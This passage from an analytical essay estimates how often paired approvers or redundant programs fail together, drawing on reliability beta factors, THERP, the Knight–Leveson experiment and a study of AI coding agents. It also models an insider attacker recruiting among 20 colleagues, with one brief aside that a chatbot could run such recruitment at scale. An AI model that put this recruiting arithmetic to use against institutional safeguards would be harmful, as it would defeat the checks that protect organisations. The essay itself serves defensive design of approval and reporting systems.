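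Reliability engineers use a similar model for backup pumps and power supplies. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe its usual measure, the beta factor, which is the share of each component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. They give typical values of 1 to 10 percent for well-designed equipment, and higher ones where components share an environment, a design or maintenance. Applied to two approvers with a 5 percent risk each, the beta factor has this effect:

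| Beta factor | *c* | Chance that both approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.70% |
| 40% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Two colleagues who trained together and read the same screen probably have more in common than two well-separated pumps do, so a figure above 10 percent is plausible for them.

Analysts of nuclear plant accidents face a related problem, because one mistake by an operator can make the next more likely. THERP, a method from a 1983 handbook, has formulas for low, moderate and high dependence between errors. If the second error would have a 5 percent chance on its own, they raise it to about 10, 19 and 53 percent once the first has happened. With *c* at 2 percent, the equivalent figure for the two approvers is 42 percent. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note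 that the handbook gave no documented basis for its levels of dependence, though analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Their own estimates of dependence, from student operators on a simulator, range from 20 to 100 percent, but each rests on one or two double failures in at most 16 trials.

### Programs with the same mistakes

Software provides much better evidence. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and having a computer take a majority vote of the results, on the assumption that the teams would make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to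 discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed only 702 times in a million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. For example, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

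A second program was still very useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 tests in a million, while one program alone failed on 702. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on fewer than one. An average pair shared only about 2 percent of its failures, but because each program failed so rarely, this made joint failure some 36 times as common as it would have been under independence. Likewise, the harder each approver is to compromise separately, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from common causes.

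Some supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, which covered one small program, Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may work less well than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the million-test experiment and supports both earlier findings. It tested 48 programs written in three programming languages by AI coding agents, using models from several developers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, most commonly because they had drawn the wrong circle around three points. Voting in threes still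 cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by removing mistakes that only one program made, though shared mistakes remained. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. An employer who has AI systems from several suppliers check the same request should likewise expect a real benefit, but a smaller one than if the systems failed independently.

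Measuring *c* for people would be much harder. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Even a modest claim about approvers needs many trials. If an institution tested 1,200 pairs and never saw both people give in, it could say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate of both giving in was no higher than about 0.25 percent. It could run that many tests with forged emails, but hardly with bribes or months of friendship.

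### Approaching twenty people

An attacker may also approach more people than he needs. Suppose 20 people have access, any two of them can carry out the act together, and each gives in with probability 5 percent, now independently of the others. Of those who refuse, a share *r* report the approach in time to stop the act. The attacker succeeds if at least two people give in and nobody reports.

If *r* is 20 percent, each person has a 5 percent chance of giving in, a 19 percent chance of refusing and reporting, and a 76 percent chance of refusing and keeping quiet. The working is then:

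- Nobody reports: 0.81²⁰ = 1.478 percent.
- Nobody reports and nobody gives in: 0.76²⁰ = 0.413 percent.
- Nobody reports and exactly one person gives in: 20 × 0.05 × 0.76¹⁹ = 0.544 percent.

Subtracting the second and third figures from the first leaves 0.52 percent. If *r* is only 2 percent, the same steps give 68.1 − 23.9 − 25.7, or about 18 percent.

| Share of refusers who report (*r*) | Nobody reports | Attacker succeeds |
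|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 26% |
| 2% | 68% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

An attacker who approaches only two people needs both to give in, so he succeeds 0.25 percent of the time whatever the reporting rate *r*. If a fifth of refusers report, approaching 20 people doubles his chance of success, but somebody raises the alarm in more than 98 percent of attempts. If only one refuser in 50 reports, approaching 20 people multiplies his chance by 74. The higher reporting rate is within the range found in phishing exercises, and the lower one may be more realistic when people would have to report a friend.

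If each person gave in 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the attacker would succeed in 0.03 percent of attempts at the higher reporting rate and 1.2 percent at the lower.

The attacker could also improve his odds by approaching fewer or more than 20 people, depending on how many refusers report him. If a fifth of them do, he does best by approaching eight or nine people, which gives him a 1.5 percent chance of success. If one in 50 does, he does best with about 43, which gives him a 29 percent chance.

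The recruiter improves his odds further by asking people one at a time and stopping once two have agreed, because he then makes no unnecessary requests. With 20 people available, the chance that two agree before anyone reports is 4.2 percent at the higher reporting rate and 21 percent at the lower. A human recruiter would find it hard to keep 18 other friendships going while he waited for an answer. A chatbot could do this easily, so it may make far fewer improper requests than it has conversations.

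### Omissions that favor the attacker

Reports that managers ignore, or that arrive too late, do not count towards *r*. If 20 percent of refusers report but managers act in time on only half the reports, the effective rate is 10 percent and the attacker's chance rises from 0.5 to 4.1 percent.

A compromised recipient is worse, because one person can suppress every report. If all reports go to one security officer who has an independent 5 percent chance of working for the attacker, the overall chance at the 20 percent reporting rate is

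0.95 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 26.4 ≈ 1.8 percent

which is more than three times the original figure. This isn't far-fetched. Bunn and Sagan quote a senior Russian nuclear security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries". Sending each report to two officers who are independent of each other would bring the figure back to about 0.6 percent.

Some deceptions don't look like an approach to the people they target. A person who ignores a forged order because she is busy has refused without noticing anything to report, so *r* may be close to zero. If a deception works on everyone, nobody refuses and nobody reports it, so no reporting system can reduce the attacker's chance of success below the probability of that happening.

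But a message that fools two people may not fool 20. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of shared failure, all set to give any pair of components a beta factor of 20 percent. In systems of 30 components, the average number that failed at the first breakdown ranged from 1.24 to 6 across the models. So even a good estimate of how often two approvers fail together would not be enough to work out how often a whole department does.

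The calculation also treats everyone as equally persuadable. Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 give in 2 percent of the time and the other two 32 percent of the time, which keeps the average at 5 percent. An attacker who could identify those two and approached only them would succeed 10 percent of the time. An attacker who improved his offer after each refusal would also do better than the table shows, because each person he approached would be more likely to give in than the last.

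### Omissions that favor the institution

Agreeing in a conversation is easier than committing the crime. If half of those who agreed quietly backed out, the attacker's chance would fall to about 0.2 percent at the higher reporting rate and 6 percent at the lower. The two who agreed may also be strangers who must trust each other, and either could confess.

Approaching more people might raise or lower the reporting rate. The social shirking described in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* could lower it if people can see that the whole department got the same message. A private approach should cause less shirking, because each person thinks they are the only one. Bunn argued against Sagan that numbers can also make people braver. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a larger force to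 be more likely to stand and fight. An employee who learns that colleagues have already reported the same recruiter may also find it easier to report.

### What each design change alters

| Change | What it alters | Effect on the illustrative figures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate information for each approver | *c* | Cutting *c* from 2% to 0.5% lowers the chance that both approve from 2.1% to 0.7% |
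| Random pairing | Whether two people who gave in can act together | With *r* at 2%, the attacker's chance falls from 18% to 1.7% |
| Delay before the act | The share of reports that arrive in time | Doubling the effective *r* from 10% to 20% lowers it from 4.1% to 0.5% |
| Protected reporting | The share of refusers who report | Raising *r* from 2% to 10% lowers it from 18% to 4.1% |

Separate information helps only if the attacker can't corrupt both sources, so two screens fed by one server count as one source. Yang and Park found weaker dependence between actions that operators performed in different areas of the display, which also suggests that separation helps, but they had too little data to show how much is enough.

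For random pairing, suppose managers divide the 20 people into ten pairs by lot after the attacker has made his approaches. He now needs two people who gave in to land in the same pair. With *r* at 2 percent, his chance is

0.981²⁰ − (0.981² − 0.05²)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 percent

where the first term is the chance that nobody reports, and the second is the chance that nobody reports and no pair consists of two people who gave in. This is the largest reduction in the table, and it doesn't require anyone to be braver or more observant. It wears off with repeated draws, though, as rotation does for the people who approve access to model weights. Two conspirators among the 20 are more likely than not to be paired within 13 draws.

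A delay compensates for that weakness if it gives reports time to arrive, but it also gives the attacker more time to recruit. It is therefore most useful between the second approval and the act, when the attacker already has the two people he needs and anyone who refused him can still report him.
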